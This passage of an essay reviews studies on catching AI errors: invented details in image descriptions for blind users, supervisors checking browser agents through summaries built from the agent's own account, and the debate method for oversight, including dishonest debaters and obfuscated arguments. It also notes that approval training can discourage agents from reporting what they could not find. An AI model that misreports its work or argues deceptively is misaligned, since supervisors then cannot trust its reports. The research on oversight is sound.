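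A user can ask for what she needs in follow-up questions. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 551 diary entries from 20 blind and low-vision people who were given an app for two weeks. In 68% of entries, the participant asked at least one question after the first description, usually to learn about a less obvious detail or have a label read out word for word.

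The first descriptions were very accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. The app did much worse when answering questions, giving wrong answers to 22.2% of requests and declining to answer another 10.8%. When the question was about text or graphics, 34.6% of answers contained something invented. These errors were hard to notice. For example, the app gave a dose as 200 mg where the packet had 100 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Asking questions can expose an omission, but it also produced many of the false statements. The good first descriptions may have led participants to trust the answers more than they should have. The app ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. All the participants were experienced users, so beginners might notice even fewer errors.

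In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images. The most common error they met in product descriptions was missing critical information, such as a brand name or ingredients. The photograph is part of the cause. The researchers tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model was right for 98% of the clear photos, but only 75% of those with a flaw such as blur, poor framing or rotation, and 69% of those with several flaws. Respondents found such flaws hard to detect and fix, even with apps that guide them in taking the photo. An assistant that reports "the left side of the label is out of the picture" would tell the user that something is missing and how to capture it.

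Users catch errors by feeling or smelling the object, taking another photo, trying a second app or asking someone who can see. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the comparison between apps. Three models each described an image three times. A program then merged the nine descriptions into one text, with phrases like "a marble or glass top", and listed where the models agreed, where they disagreed and what only one of them mentioned. Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in the descriptions of nine difficult images, three with each kind of display.

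| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False alarms among reports of wrong or speculative claims | 5 of 23 | 17 of 86 | 13 of 104 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The share of false alarms fell from 22% to 13%, so participants weren't simply becoming suspicious of everything. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one description does, which must explain some of the rise in reports. We can't tell from the counts what share of the errors people caught. Participants also knew they were supposed to look for errors, and someone reading a medicine label in a hurry might not look for them.

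Over 90% of the reports made with several descriptions relied on a disagreement between them. Comparing descriptions will miss an error that all the models make, but it can reveal an omission, such as when only one description mentions a warning label.

Stating uncertainty in words or percentages is a simpler remedy, but a single figure doesn't work well for a long description. Chen and colleagues point out that a user who is told "there's a 20% chance I could be wrong" can't tell which of a dozen claims to doubt. Their merged version could attach a figure to each detail, such as "marble (56%) or glass (33%)". These percentages measure how often the models' answers matched, and matching answers can still be wrong. Leaving uncertainty out is also risky. *CANVAS* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind users trusted confidently worded captions too much.

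### Checking an agent's work from its own account

Someone who supervises an AI agent can usually open the full record of what it did, but that record may run to hundreds of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

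The researchers began with the agent's ordinary display, which lists every step, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed.

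The researchers then prepared three shorter displays by hand and asked participants whether finished answers were correct. Each person judged one correct and two wrong answers with each display, and could still open the full record.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
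| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. One participant preferred the checklist because it was the only display that showed what the agent couldn't find. But each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the differences.

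For a fairer test, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with links into the full record, and compared this with the full record alone. Participants made 48 judgments with each display, half of them about wrong answers. They judged 37 correctly with the new display and 35 with the full record alone. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the difference came from two correct answers they rejected when using the full record alone.

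The new display saved people about 40 seconds on each error they caught. It also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the plain record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks on the checklist caused this. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a tick beside it.

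Links to evidence help people confirm what the agent reported, but are less useful for judging whether it looked in enough places. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". In the aquarium task, a line such as "youth price not found; I used an estimate" would have alerted all six users to the problem. But the linked display already listed assumptions and unmet requirements, and people still missed almost half the wrong answers, so such lines aren't enough on their own. Training on approval can also discourage an agent from writing them.

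Programmers have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes had a defect that produced no error message. When they missed one of these defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

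Agents' records often contain enough to expose a mistake. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence of the error before they failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it, which amounts to about 63% of all failures. A summary that lists this evidence first might help a supervisor more than one that retells the steps in order, though the study didn't test this on people.

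To find the contradictions, the user needs the sources as well as the agent's conclusions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asked three AI models to find errors in written answers, with and without the source documents. Without the sources, the models flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25–57% when they had them. Using a more capable model did not make up for missing sources. A supervisor who asks a second AI system to check an agent's summary should therefore give that system the original pages too.

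### Letting two assistants argue

A user is less exposed to one assistant's omissions if a second assistant gains by revealing them. Suppose one assistant argues that she should take a flat and the other argues that she shouldn't. If the first mentions the fresh paint but not the damp, the second has a reason to tell her about the damp. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems argue before a human judge, who sees much less than they do, and the one the judge finds more convincing wins. Irving and his colleagues hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy, because the opponent could expose a lie.

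The debaters can also reduce a question that is too big for the judge to one she can answer. In an example from the paper, a debater claims a count of the prime numbers below a large number, say a million. It must also state how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The debater then divides that half again. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

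The paper's main experiment was a small version of the proposal without language. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from four or six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole digit. One argued for the correct label and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They couldn't alter the pixels, so, like Guo and Spiess's assistant, they could mislead only through their choice of which ones to reveal. The judge then picked whichever of the two labels fitted the revealed pixels better.

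| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar must name its label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Each figure is the share of digits on which the honest debater won. In the last column, the researchers tried all nine wrong labels for each digit and counted the liar as winning if any of them succeeded. Making the liar choose a label first helped the honest debater because he could then pick pixels that ruled out that label.

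The remaining errors show how hard it is to prove that something is missing. The liar did best by claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would need to point to the gap where an 8 has an extra stroke. The rules let it reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so it couldn't show the judge that gap.

Later experiments used text instead of pixels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The judges therefore knew that the marked quotations were in the story, even though the arguments around them might be false. For comparison, other judges questioned a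 single model, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judges became less accurate when the researchers made the single adviser more persuasive, but more accurate when they made both debaters more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason to be wary of a lone persuasive adviser. It finds that being right gives language models less of an advantage in persuading people than it gives humans.

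These results probably overstate how much debate would add for an assistant that shares its user's goals, because such an assistant would not defend a wrong answer on purpose. They are more relevant when the user can't tell whether the assistant is mistaken or has other aims.

Debate helps less reliably when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that earlier studies of this kind found no consistent improvement over judges who answered unaided. In their own experiments, reading a debate raised people's accuracy on claims about unfamiliar science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%, although guessing between the two statements would have scored 50%. A single adviser made no significant difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a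 smaller improvement for claims about COVID-19, from 63.2% to 70.1%. When Carro and colleagues used weaker language models as judges, the results were mixed, and accuracy fell in some settings.

A dishonest debater can also build an argument with so many parts that the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step fails. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The method used for counting primes would fail against such an argument, because it works only if the opponent can tell which half contains the error.

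For everyday help, the main drawback of a debate between two assistants is how much the user has to read. The debates in Khan and colleagues' study ran to as many as 900 words, which might be worthwhile for a medicine label but not for a tin of soup. And if the dose is outside the photograph, the assistants can't find it by debating, so one of them needs to ask her to turn the packet round.
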